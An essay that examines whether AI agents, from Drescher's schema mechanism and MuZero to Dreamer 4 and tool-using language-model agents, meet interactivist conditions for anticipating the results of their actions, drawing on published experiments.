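Sutton and others regard predictions of this kind as a form of knowledge, partly because an agent can check them against its own experience without a person's help. Bickhard's requirement of system-detectable error is much the same. In 2019, Alex Kearney and Patrick Pilarski objected that nobody had worked out what makes a prediction count as knowledge. Philosophers usually require knowledge to be justified as well as true, and an accurate prediction might be neither well supported nor useful. Kearney and other colleagues later argued that accuracy can be a misleading measure of a prediction's usefulness. For example, a robot that stays in the middle of a large room can predict contact with a wall with almost no error by always predicting zero. This prediction would not help the robot find its way along a corridor.

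The interactivist can accept this criticism, because a constant prediction is not specific to any outcome and could not help the robot choose. But interactivism is a theory of representation, not knowledge, and a representation can be unjustified. The claim that *all* knowledge consists of such predictions is harder to defend because, like Bickhard's theory, it has difficulty with numbers and dinosaurs.

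### The schema mechanism

Other researchers began with Piaget and tried to build programs that develop as he thought infants do. Drescher's *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (1987) described a program that would come to treat objects as persisting when it could not perceive them. Drescher gave the full account in *Made-Up Minds* (1991).

The program controls a simulated robot in a world of 7 by 7 squares. The robot has ten possible actions. It can move its hand or its gaze one square in any of four directions, and it can open or close the hand. It receives about 140 on-or-off signals, called items. For example, one item is on when something touches the left side of the hand. At the start, the program contains almost no information about how actions affect items.

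It records what it learns in schemas. A schema consists of a context, an action and a result, and it predicts that the action will produce the result in that context. The program begins with a bare schema for each action and fills in the rest from statistics. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, illustrates this with the action of closing the hand:

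1. The program finds that the robot sometimes ends up holding something after it closes its hand, so it creates a schema with that result.
2. The new schema is unreliable, because there is often nothing to grasp.
3. The program finds that the schema is more reliable when something is touching the left of the hand, so it creates another schema with that touch as its context.

This technique, marginal attribution, can detect a result that rarely follows an action in general but reliably follows it under the right conditions.

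The program can also create new items. When a schema is unreliable overall but tends to keep working for a while once it has worked, the program can add an item for whatever condition makes the schema work, even if no combination of existing items matches that condition. For example, if reaching to a certain place often results in touching something, the new item can stay on while the robot looks away. In this way, the program begins to treat objects as persistent. The new items are also a direct use of implicit definition, because the condition each one stands for is fixed only by how an action would turn out.

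Ramstad reports that the original program learned to grasp objects, move its hand and gaze, bring objects into clear view, and expect to see its hand where it had moved it. The publisher of *Made-Up Minds* says the program reproduced several early milestones in an infant's concept of a persistent object. Ramstad then rewrote the program for an ordinary workstation and concluded from twenty runs that the results came from the published ideas rather than hidden details of the first version. But he did not implement every part, and he asked Drescher many questions by email and telephone. His work is therefore good evidence that the learning method works, but weaker evidence that the published description is enough to reproduce the results.

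The original schema mechanism meets all three conditions. It makes separate predictions for different actions, uses them to plan a route to states it has assigned value, and revises their reliability when they fail. Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs. With ten actions and 140 items, it has to compare 1,400 action-item pairs before any schema has a context, and each new schema or item adds more. The original ran on a machine with thousands of processors, and Ramstad thought memory still limited what it learned.

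The programmer also chose the items. Stojanov and colleagues describe one schema with the context "hand in front of mouth", which looks like a ready-made statement about the world. An interactivist can treat this label as a convenience for the human reader, because the program needs only a signal that is on or off. A frog does not choose its inputs either, since it begins life with its receptors already in place.

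### Corridors and rhythms

Stojanov and colleagues built an agent, Petitagé, that starts with a fixed sequence of movements such as forward, right and left. It tries to carry out the sequence in a maze and skips any movement that a wall blocks. In one experiment, the sequences it completed averaged 19.6 movements in a maze of corridors and 26.9 in an open one. The researchers compared the sequences and found that they tended to group by maze.

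This is a good example of differentiation in Bickhard's sense. But the researchers did the grouping and had switched off the agent's navigation for the experiment, so the result does not show that Petitagé used the difference to anticipate anything.

In the same survey, Stojanov and colleagues discuss a robot controller by Sunil Cherian and Wade Troxell, who appealed explicitly to Bickhard. Activity in the connections between the controller's behaviours was supposed to indicate what the robot could do next. But the designers had set those connections by hand, so the robot could not learn new indications.

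Buisson (2004), in *A rhythm recognition computer program to advocate interactivist perception*, took on a much smaller task. Someone taps a rhythm on one key of a keyboard, and the program, Tam-Tam, tries to predict when the next tap will come. It runs several internal rhythms at once instead of recording the taps. It begins with a single steady beat and stretches or compresses its rhythms to fit. If none fits well, it creates variants by inserting, deleting or replacing notes, and keeps those that predict best. The rhythm with the best record supplies the next prediction. Stojanov and colleagues report that the program took only about 400 lines of code.

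Buisson claims that the program learns increasingly complex rhythms and that its internal processes represent them in the interactivist sense. The learning illustrates Bickhard's variation and selection well. The claim about representation is doubtful, because Tam-Tam predicts what the user will do, not the results of its own possible actions, and its predictions select among rhythms rather than actions. Only the effect of a mismatch on later processing clearly satisfies the conditions for anticipation. Running an internal rhythm has no effect on the person at the keyboard, even if that counts as a kind of action. A later article, *Anticipative coordinated cognitive processes for interactivist and Piagetian theories*, improved on this by adding an algorithm for reaching goals.

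### Chains of interactions in a maze

*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) tested an agent whose basic units are interactions, each of which combines an action with its result. Stepping forward successfully and bumping into a wall are thus different interactions. The agent remembers which interactions have followed which, but does not keep track of where it is. If a successful step has often followed a left turn, turning left again will lead it to propose a step. It favours interactions that are both likely and highly valued. If the interaction that occurs differs from the one it intended, the attempt has failed, and the agent stores the one that occurred.

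This agent meets all three conditions more simply than the schema mechanism does. It anticipates the result of a particular action, chooses on that basis, and learns from the difference between the intended and the actual result.

Hadfi compared the enactive agent with a standard reinforcement-learning agent in a small maze, where new food appeared every 200 time steps. When both could look only a short way ahead, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60, and the standard agent about 20. The enactive agent's score fell as Hadfi allowed longer chains, which took a long time to carry out and evaluate and kept the agent in one part of the maze. Breaking them up with random actions helped. Long chains are difficult because there are so many of them, with over a million possible chains of length ten even when there are only four basic interactions.

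The comparison is weaker evidence about foraging than the scores suggest. Hadfi gave the enactive agent a value of 10 for a successful step, −1 for a bump and −0.3 for a turn, but no value for food, so food played no part in what it anticipated. It found food because its values favoured walking, whereas the standard agent received rewards for reaching food. Hadfi also concludes that the enactive agent learned to avoid bumps and other negative interactions, partly because their number varied less between runs over time. Less variation shows that the agent's behaviour became more regular, but the number of bumps could have stayed the same.

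The commentary *Anticipatory?* makes similar complaints about a later program in this tradition, Filipo Perotto's anticipatory learner, which it calls "trivially constructivist". It grants that the program may model how people learn about things from experience, but argues that it does not model how they learn by reflecting on their own activity, which Bickhard assigns to higher levels of knowing. It adds that signals resembling hunger or pain cannot explain curiosity.

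These programs all work in worlds with a handful of actions and signals that their designers chose in advance. Agents that predict the effects of actions from camera images or video games now mostly use deep neural networks, which learn their own internal variables.

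## Learned world models in reinforcement learning

A model-free reinforcement-learning agent learns directly from the rewards it receives, without predicting anything else about its surroundings. A model-based agent also learns a world model of how its actions affect the next state and reward. It can then try out sequences of actions in the model, called imagined sequences, before acting in the world.

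*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes two uses of learned world models. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose its next action. For example, a robot at a door might compare the predicted results of pushing and pulling, then do whichever looks better. In background planning, the agent uses the model to train a policy. The robot practises on imagined doors and later follows its policy without using the model. Only decision-time planning requires the agent to have a prediction available when it chooses, as Bickhard's frog does.

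### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

Dreamer is a family of agents that rely on background planning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested its fourth version, Dreamer 4, on the video game Minecraft, where players dig up materials and make tools from them. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which takes some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of human players and never practised in the game itself. It works as follows:

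1. An encoder compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation. It learns to do this together with a decoder that rebuilds the frame, including patches that the researchers have hidden from the encoder.
2. A dynamics model takes the latent representations of recent frames, together with the player's actions, and predicts the next latent representation.
3. Further outputs of the same network learn from the recordings to predict rewards and to copy what the players did in each task. This gives the agent its first policy.
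4. The agent then practises in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts what follows, and the policy picks again. The reward predictor scores each step.
5. A value estimate predicts the total reward still to come. If an imagined sequence turns out better than this estimate, training makes its actions more likely. If it turns out worse, training makes them less likely.

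Suppose the value estimate is 0.8 and the imagined sequence earns a reward of 1 ten steps later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so this one counts as 0.97. That is higher than the estimate, so the policy becomes more likely to choose those actions again.

The researchers tried to keep the agent's goals from distorting its predictions. The part of the network that predicts frames receives the agent's actions but not its current task. They also trained it on a representative sample of the recordings, because favouring successful stretches of play would have made its predictions too optimistic. In Friston's account, by contrast, the same probabilities encode both an animal's preferences and its predictions.

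Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, using a fixed series of prompts to guide it through the intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, learned to copy the players and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The diamond rate is low, but earlier agents had found diamonds only after practising in the game. One of these was DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

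### Whether the predictions follow the actions

The first of the three functional conditions for anticipation requires a state specific to the outcome of an action. A video model could produce convincing video without meeting this condition, by predicting what usually happens next regardless of what the agent does.

To check for this, the Dreamer 4 researchers had a person play inside several world models as if each were the real game. The 16 tasks included digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model, five in the larger version of Oasis, and none in the smaller version or in Lucid-v1. Oasis failed at building because, after the player placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures the player hadn't built. It seems to have learned what tends to appear after a few blocks rather than what placing one block does. Dreamer 4's developers ran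 the comparison themselves, but the difference is large. Their model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

A second experiment measured how much action data the model needs. The researchers trained versions of the model on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. They compared these with a version trained without actions and one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85% of the improvement between those two versions on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. With 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%. A version given actions only for Minecraft's main world still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement on the same measures when tested on two other worlds that look very different.

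These results may seem awkward for interactivism, because the model learned mostly from video rather than from acting. An interactivist can answer that the video taught the model only which frames tend to follow which, and that its predictions were about the results of actions only once it had some actions to connect with the video. This describes the method fairly, but it makes acting a much smaller part of learning than Bickhard's theory would suggest.

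The researchers also trained the model on recordings of a robot. People could then steer the simulated robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel, but this was a demonstration without success rates. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) examines the same question for the world models in which robots learn their policies.

### Two rooms of different colours

Dreamer 4's latent representations have to contain enough information for the decoder to rebuild each frame. *MuDreamer* (2024) says that reconstruction in DreamerV3 forces everything about an observation through the model's hidden state. An earlier system, MuZero, showed that an agent can plan well without reconstructing its observations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero, a leading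 program, at all three board games, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules.

MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state, then updates this state for each action it considers. From every hidden state it predicts the immediate reward, the value and the policy (how strongly its search would favour each action). Training corrects only these three predictions, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to rebuild the observation.

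Two rooms might be identical except that one has red walls and the other blue. In both, the chest on the left contains a coin worth a reward of 1, and the chest on the right is empty. MuZero could use the same hidden state for both rooms, since every reward, value and best action is the same.

A system trained to reconstruct its observations would be penalised for giving a red room and a blue room the same hidden state. Let the redness of a wall be 1 in the red room and 0 in the blue one. If both rooms have the same hidden state, the decoder must produce the same output for both. If the rooms are equally common, its best output is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 for every point on the wall. Training can remove this error only by giving the rooms different hidden states. MuZero might also encode the colour, but its training does not penalise it for leaving the colour out.

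*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains MuZero's success through value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the world for a given set of policies if it gives the right value for each policy, even if it gets other things wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that fewer models qualify when they must give correct values for more policies and more ways of assigning value. If someone moved the coin to the right-hand chest in every blue room, a model that merged the rooms would no longer qualify.

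MuZero's hidden state works much like an implicit definition of the situations in which the same actions would lead to the same rewards. But MuZero predicts a narrower range of outcomes than Bickhard has in mind. He treats looking at a wall as an interaction and seeing red as one of its possible outcomes, even if no reward depends on the colour. A child who walks into her repainted bedroom is surprised, although she can still do everything there that she did before. Dreamer can predict the colour of a wall, so it covers more of what Bickhard means by an outcome.

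MuZero is nevertheless closer to his theory, because it uses its predictions when choosing actions. Before each move, it simulates possible continuations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari games. DreamerV3 chooses actions directly from its policy, without looking ahead. The two designs are also easy to combine. When Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well, its model became slightly more accurate, but its behaviour did not change substantially.

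### Extracting a model from a policy

Not every agent has a separate part that one can call its world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term for video generators and simulators as well as predictive models, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this last claim for agents that can achieve many different goals. Their proof makes several assumptions:

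- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* steps in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Goals may also offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or fetching an engineer.

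Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that for *n* greater than 1, an observer who knows only the agent's policy can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a robot sees that a door is unlocked, and a push opens it with probability 0.9. If the robot manages goals of up to 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. If it manages only 11 steps, the limit rises to 0.14. A much less reliable robot, with δ = 0.9, would have to manage 901 steps for the limit to be 0.045. The theorem guarantees little about rare events. If *P* were 0.001, the first robot's limit would be 0.0047, almost five times *P*.

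The observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. The robot has to push the door ten times, and the door swings shut after each push. Before starting, the robot must commit to either the goal that the door opens at most *r* times or the goal that it opens more than *r* times. Its first action reveals which goal it chose. With *r* = 8, it should choose "more than 8", which has a probability of 0.74. With *r* = 9, it should choose "at most 9", which has a probability of 0.65. The observer sees the robot switch between 8 and 9, and a perfect agent would switch there only if *P* were between about 0.84 and 0.93. More pushes would narrow this range.

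Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every stage of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A second theorem shows that even if such an agent is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action, its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. A robot that has one move to open a door needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It would push whether the chances of success were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1.

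The assumption that the agent can see the whole state excludes most realistic cases, such as a door whose lock is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that cannot see the whole state.

### Whether the agent uses the extracted model

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to predict the results of its actions, but not that the agent makes such predictions. An agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and goal. This agent would satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so an observer could work out from its choices that a push opens the door nine times in ten, much as physicists learn about fusion from Bickhard's neutrino detector. But the agent only finds the entry and acts. Nothing in it is specific to the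 door's opening, so it fails the first functional condition.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also distinguish the true probabilities, which their method recovers, from whatever model the agent may rely on.

A defender of the theorem might reply that no real agent could store such a table, so any agent that handles so many goals must compute something like predictions. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the agent's internal workings, so testing it requires examining them. In interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, researchers sometimes do this by changing an internal state that seems to stand for some fact about the environment. If the agent then acts as if the fact had changed, the state plays a part in its choices.

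An agent may also use predictions that nobody can extract from its behaviour. A frog that anticipates a single strike has only an immediate goal, so the second theorem applies to it. The strike might depend on a state specific to its outcome, even though the frog's choices would not reveal how likely it was to succeed. An observer's ability to extract a model is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent anticipates anything.

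### Removing the search

To test the second condition, that the agent uses its predictions in selecting what to do, researchers can stop it from looking ahead. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, a box-pushing puzzle and the control of simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale from 0, for a randomly initialised policy, to 100, for the full system. All three of the following versions acted without searching when tested:

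| Use of the model during training | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looking one step ahead to correct the policy | 46.7 |
| Searching further ahead to correct the policy | 68.5 |
| Looking one step ahead to correct the policy, and searching to choose moves | 66.7 |

Search clearly improves learning, whether the agent uses it to correct its policy or to gain more useful experience. It seems to matter less once training is over. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) summarises the earlier study as finding that search after training adds little in most tasks, and suggests that the policy may already have been close to perfect. In the paper's own experiments with two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout, MuZero did much better with search than without it at every stage of training. Some of this advantage may have come from its value estimates rather than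 the model.

The original study of MuZero also found that the benefit depends on the game. In Atari games, the trained agent played well using its policy alone, and further search helped only slightly. In Go, it played as well as a program with a perfect simulator, even when both had up to ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with only about a tenth of a second per move. MuZero therefore meets the second condition, but in some games its predictions rarely change what it does.

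He and colleagues also found that the model's predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that produced its training data. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its policy steers the search towards familiar actions, but its predictions are still least reliable for actions it rarely takes. For an interactivist, this is a serious weakness, because Bickhard holds that representations of complex things consist largely of indications the system is not acting on.

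The Dreamer systems use their predictions earlier, during training. Dreamer 4 reached each stage of the game more often and more quickly with imagined practice than without it. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 by preventing either the errors in reconstructing observations or the errors in predicting reward and value from shaping the model's representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors. These experiments show that a world model can greatly improve a policy. But once the policy is trained, DreamerV3 could lose the part that predicts the next latent representation and still select exactly the same actions. It meets the second condition only indirectly, through what it learned from imagined practice.

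### When a prediction fails

The third condition is that a mismatch changes the system's later processing. In DreamerV3, this happens through training, which adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors. Suppose its latent representation had only two values, "open door" and "shut door", and the model gave "open door" a probability of 0.66 after a push. Leaving out some refinements, the error would be −ln 0.66 = 0.42 if the door opened and −ln 0.34 = 1.08 if it stayed shut. DreamerV3 keeps learning from stored experience while it interacts with its environment, so a failed prediction can eventually affect what it does.

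Dreamer 4 did not learn during its test games, so no training error could change how it played. The same is true of a MuZero agent once training has ended. During training, errors in MuZero's predictions of reward and value do change it, so it meets all three conditions. Whether a training error is an error for the agent itself is a separate question.

An agent that has stopped learning can still respond to failure, but it may not be responding because it had predicted something else. For example, a robot might search ahead as MuZero does but see only the current camera image. Its model predicts that a push will open a door, but the door is jammed. The image after the push is the same as before, so the search selects the same action and the robot pushes again. The robot kept no record of its prediction, so it cannot compare the prediction with the result.

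If the robot's input had included earlier images and actions, it might have learned to try something else when a door does not move after a push. DreamerV3 can do this because its hidden state carries information about its last action, and its encoder combines this state with each new image. One could test whether an expectation plays any part by changing only what the hidden state predicts, while keeping the image and the record of past actions the same. If the agent's next action never changed, it would be reacting to what had happened and not to a mismatch between its prediction and the outcome.

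Engineers often deal with inaccurate models by having the agent plan, carry out a few actions and then plan again from wherever it ends up. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this a common but partial solution. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction even if the agent does not detect the error.

Some recent work on robots makes the comparison explicit. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cites CheckVLA, a system that uses an action-conditioned world model to verify a robot's actions during execution. Other researchers work on world action models, which generate both actions and predictions of what the robot will observe. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) cites studies of whether these models need to predict the future while acting, and when a robot should rely on those predictions. A robot that chose a grasp because of its predicted result,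 and changed its plan when the camera showed a different one, would meet all three conditions without any further learning.

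## Whether language-model agents anticipate the results of their actions

A robot that chooses a grasp by predicting its result usually has a separate component for prediction. A typical language-model agent has one network, which continues a text of commands and results. Whether the agent anticipates those results depends on what the network computes between writing a command and reading its result, and on whether that computation affects what the agent does.

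### A command that fails

Suppose a user asks an agent which port a program uses. The harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, passes on the request. Then:

1. The model writes a command to read the file settings.txt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. The harness recognises the end of the command, pauses the model and runs the command.
3. The folder contains no such file, so the computer returns the words "file not found".
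4. The harness adds these words to the text and restarts the model.
5. The model processes the longer text and writes its next command, which might list the files in the folder.

Coding agents often make tool calls that rest on false assumptions about their environment. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs and found at least one such call in 43.9% of them, and in 32.3% of the runs that solved their task.

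At every position in the text, a language model can compute a probability for each possible next token, whether the model or a tool supplies that token. Suppose a tool returns a three-token error message, and the model gave the token that reveals the error a probability of 0.05. The surprise of that token is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. If the other two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, they would add only 0.15 and 0.07 bits, so nearly all the surprise would come from the token that reveals the error.

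This figure need not have any effect, because the harness uses the model's probabilities only to choose the tokens that the model writes. Software for running language models often skips the final step of calculating these probabilities for tokens that a tool has supplied.

A result can also be very surprising without being a failed anticipation. Suppose the file exists and contains a random eight-digit serial number. Each digit has a probability of 0.1, so the number carries 26.6 bits of surprise, about six times as much as the error, although the call has gone as intended. An indication in Bickhard's sense concerns a set of outcomes *O*, which here would include any contents the file might have. The model's probabilities imply a 95% chance that the call will return contents of some kind, but the calculation does not identify those outcomes as the ones the call was meant to produce.

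Before the result of a command arrives, the network has computed probabilities only for the result's first token. If the harness let the model keep writing, the model would produce a complete result of its own. In that sense it is ready to anticipate the result, like Ryle's man looking at the thimble, but it may have no state specific to the result when it chooses the command.

### How agent training treats tool results

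Language models first learn from large collections of text, which include error messages and records of terminal sessions, so they can predict some tool output before they call a tool. Developers later train them to act as agents. In this training they usually mask tool output, which means leaving it out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model still reads the output and can respond to it, but this training does not adjust the model to predict it.

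In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. They rewarded final answers that were exactly right and masked the passages that the search engine returned. On seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) averaged 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without it. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.3% with masking and 26.2% without it.

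These results do not show that learning to predict tool output is harmful. Without masking, the training treated retrieved passages as if the model had chosen them, making a passage more likely if the attempt turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Training the model to predict the search engine's output would make the actual passage more likely regardless of how the attempt turned out.

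Other results agree with those of Jin and colleagues. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), masking raised the average score from 34.53 to 36.07. In *SSRL* (2025), masking helped even when the model wrote the "retrieved" information itself, so the benefit cannot come only from excluding text the model did not write.

Developers also mask tool results when they train a model to imitate recorded runs. *AgentTune* (2026) weights tool calls at two, reasoning at one and tool results at zero. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, explains that a model trained on the results would learn to reproduce the contents of particular databases. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the more general reason that a model trained to predict tool output may learn to write its own prediction instead of calling the tool.

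An agent might still learn to predict results as a by-product of learning to complete tasks. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that type commands into a terminal. They trained the agents with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that masks the terminal's replies, and then measured how well each model predicted the replies in 2,168 runs recorded from a stronger model. GRPO raised one model's success on tasks like those it had trained on from 34.2% to 54.9%, but barely changed its predictions of terminal output.

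This is some evidence that ordinary agent training does not build anticipation. But the model may already have predicted terminal output well enough, and the training may have taught it to use those predictions. All these papers describe fairly small models or openly documented methods, and companies may train their largest models differently.

### Describing outcomes before choosing

Researchers can make an agent use its expectations by having it write them down. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an agent that uses websites. When it has several candidate actions, such as links it could click, a language model describes how the page would change after each one. The model then proposes a further action and describes its effects too. It scores these simulated sequences, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring one.

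*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reran WebDreamer on desktop software. The model judged each imagined sequence ten times, giving 1 point for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. A sequence judged successful four times, on the right track four times and a failure twice would average 0.6 and lose to one that averaged 0.7.

WebDreamer meets two of the three functional conditions for anticipation. It describes the specific outcome it predicts for each action, and these descriptions help determine which action it takes. But it does not compare a description with the page that actually appears. In the released code, the part that predicts outcomes receives no record of earlier steps, so it could repeatedly make the same wrong prediction about a button.

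*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system that adds the missing comparison between predicted and real observations after each action. It works out rules from the mismatches, stores them in a memory, and uses them in later predictions. It also filters out unreliable predictions before they reach the agent. Neither the predicting model nor the acting model changes, but the system as a whole meets all three conditions.

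A critic may object that the researchers built the anticipation around the language model instead of finding it in the model. An interactivist can answer that the memory and the harness are part of the system, just as the peg and the steering could be part of the same system as Cummins's grooved card. That is reasonable, but the result is then about this particular system and does not show that a language model anticipates the results of its tool calls when no one asks it to describe them.

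The value of prompted descriptions also depends on their accuracy. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well models predict the next state in text-based environments. On one set of simulated science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 56.83% to 73.08% after it saw three examples. In a simulated online shop, where results are more varied, models given examples reached only the mid-fifties in percentage accuracy. *MemWM* (2026) adds that a prediction can share most of its words with the real result and still be useless for planning. For instance, an agent might need to know whether a fridge is open, and a description of the kitchen might get only that detail wrong.

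Accurate predictions do not always help. Computer-use agents gained little from a world model when they also had tutorials. A tutorial already specifies which action to take, so the agent has less need to consider what each alternative would do. An agent can therefore act well without explicitly anticipating results.

Some systems move the prediction out of the language model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes agents for which a language model writes a simulator as an ordinary program, which the agent can then run to see what an action would do. Anyone can inspect the program, but we can learn little from its predictions about what the language model computes when it acts without one.

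### Training on the results of actions

Several groups have put tool results back into training. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), from Meta, trains the agent's own network to predict the results of its actions, instead of building a separate simulator. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduced this method. It ran a model four times on each task, kept the best run, and picked three actions and their results from that run. It then trained the model to predict each result from the action and the preceding text.

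Meta's *CWM* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model was trained on many recordings of actions and their results in a Python interpreter and in isolated computing environments. It can simulate a Python program step by step, and the developers report early results in which this simulation helps its reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the results of actions in seven domains. In one example, the model has to work out that a script will run out of memory and predict the resulting error message. The model is a simulator, so its predictions help an agent only if the agent consults them.

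Shrivastava and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their method, ECHO, adds a loss for predicting terminal output to the GRPO loss. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the average surprise per token of terminal output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 0.79 to 0.93. On two less familiar sets of tasks, the surprise fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.23.

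The agents also completed more tasks. On a public test of 89 terminal tasks, each attempted five times, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts (5.17%) after GRPO and 48 (10.79%) after ECHO. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 12 times after GRPO and 23 times after ECHO. For a version of the smaller model that had first learned from expert demonstrations, successes rose only from 34 to 35. Better prediction accompanied better action in most comparisons, but there were few successes on the public test, and models of this size are far less capable than current leading ones.

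In a further experiment, an agent already trained with ECHO continued to act and train without rewards, learning only by correcting its predictions of the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by as much as 10 percentage points on tasks that involved writing Python scripts, but on another set of tasks its best result was 3.9 points lower than before. The reported gains are the best reached during this training, so they probably overstate the benefit. Even so, they suggest that learning what commands do can help an agent choose them.

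The experiments also produced a version of the dark-room problem. When the researchers gave prediction too much weight, some agents settled into useless behaviour whose results were easy to predict. This supports Bickhard's objection to treating accurate prediction as an agent's only aim.

Raw terminal output includes many details that no agent needs to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reduces their influence by changing the loss for a token with probability *p* from −log *p* to 1 − *p*. Training then raises the token's score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) instead of 1 − *p*. If a digit of a long random identifier has a probability of 0.001, this factor falls from 0.999 to about 0.001. The method also ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Training therefore concentrates on results that the model could learn to predict, though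 these aren't always the results that matter for its task.

Outcome training makes a network's predictions more specific to its actions, and during training a mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes changes the network. It is less clear whether the trained agent uses a prediction when it selects a command. Shrivastava and colleagues intend the extra loss to shape internal states that the network also uses to choose commands. The agent could benefit from these states without predicting anything when it chooses, much as DreamerV3 benefits from imagined practice that it did during training but no longer does.

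*WMLLM* (2026) ties prediction to action more strictly. Its agent, which searches for good solutions to optimisation problems, has to predict the consequences of a candidate solution before it acts. The error in that prediction affects its reward, so the agent has a reason to predict accurately, although it could still write an accurate prediction after it had effectively decided what to do.

### When results are wrong, missing or invented

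An agent that anticipates the results of its actions should behave differently when a result is unexpected. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of terminal tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts at another set, they saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

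Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use their surroundings to fetch information they expect and seldom revise their strategy because of what they find. But an agent might register a discovery without using it, either because it treats a ready-made solution as cheating or because its current plan seems to be working. The study measures whether surprise leads to a useful change of plan, which is more than the third functional condition requires.

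Experiments with faulty tools are closer to the missing-file example. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which a tool could take too long, disappear, rename one of its inputs, or return a wrong value in the usual format. Whether agents detected a fault depended mainly on whether it produced an explicit error. Models trained to reason at length detected faults less often than otherwise similar models and took more actions, but they did not recover more often overall.

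An agent's reaction to an explicit error message is poor evidence of anticipation, because the agent can respond to the words alone. A model that has seen thousands of programmers react to "file not found" can list the folder without having expected the file to be there. A plausible but wrong value is a better test, because the agent can only notice the error by comparing the value with something else it has computed or knows.

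*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports such a test on 14 models, using altered results from web searches, a program that runs code, and a second language model. On average, agents adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often did so on questions they had answered correctly without tools. Those earlier answers provide an independent measure of what an agent might have expected.

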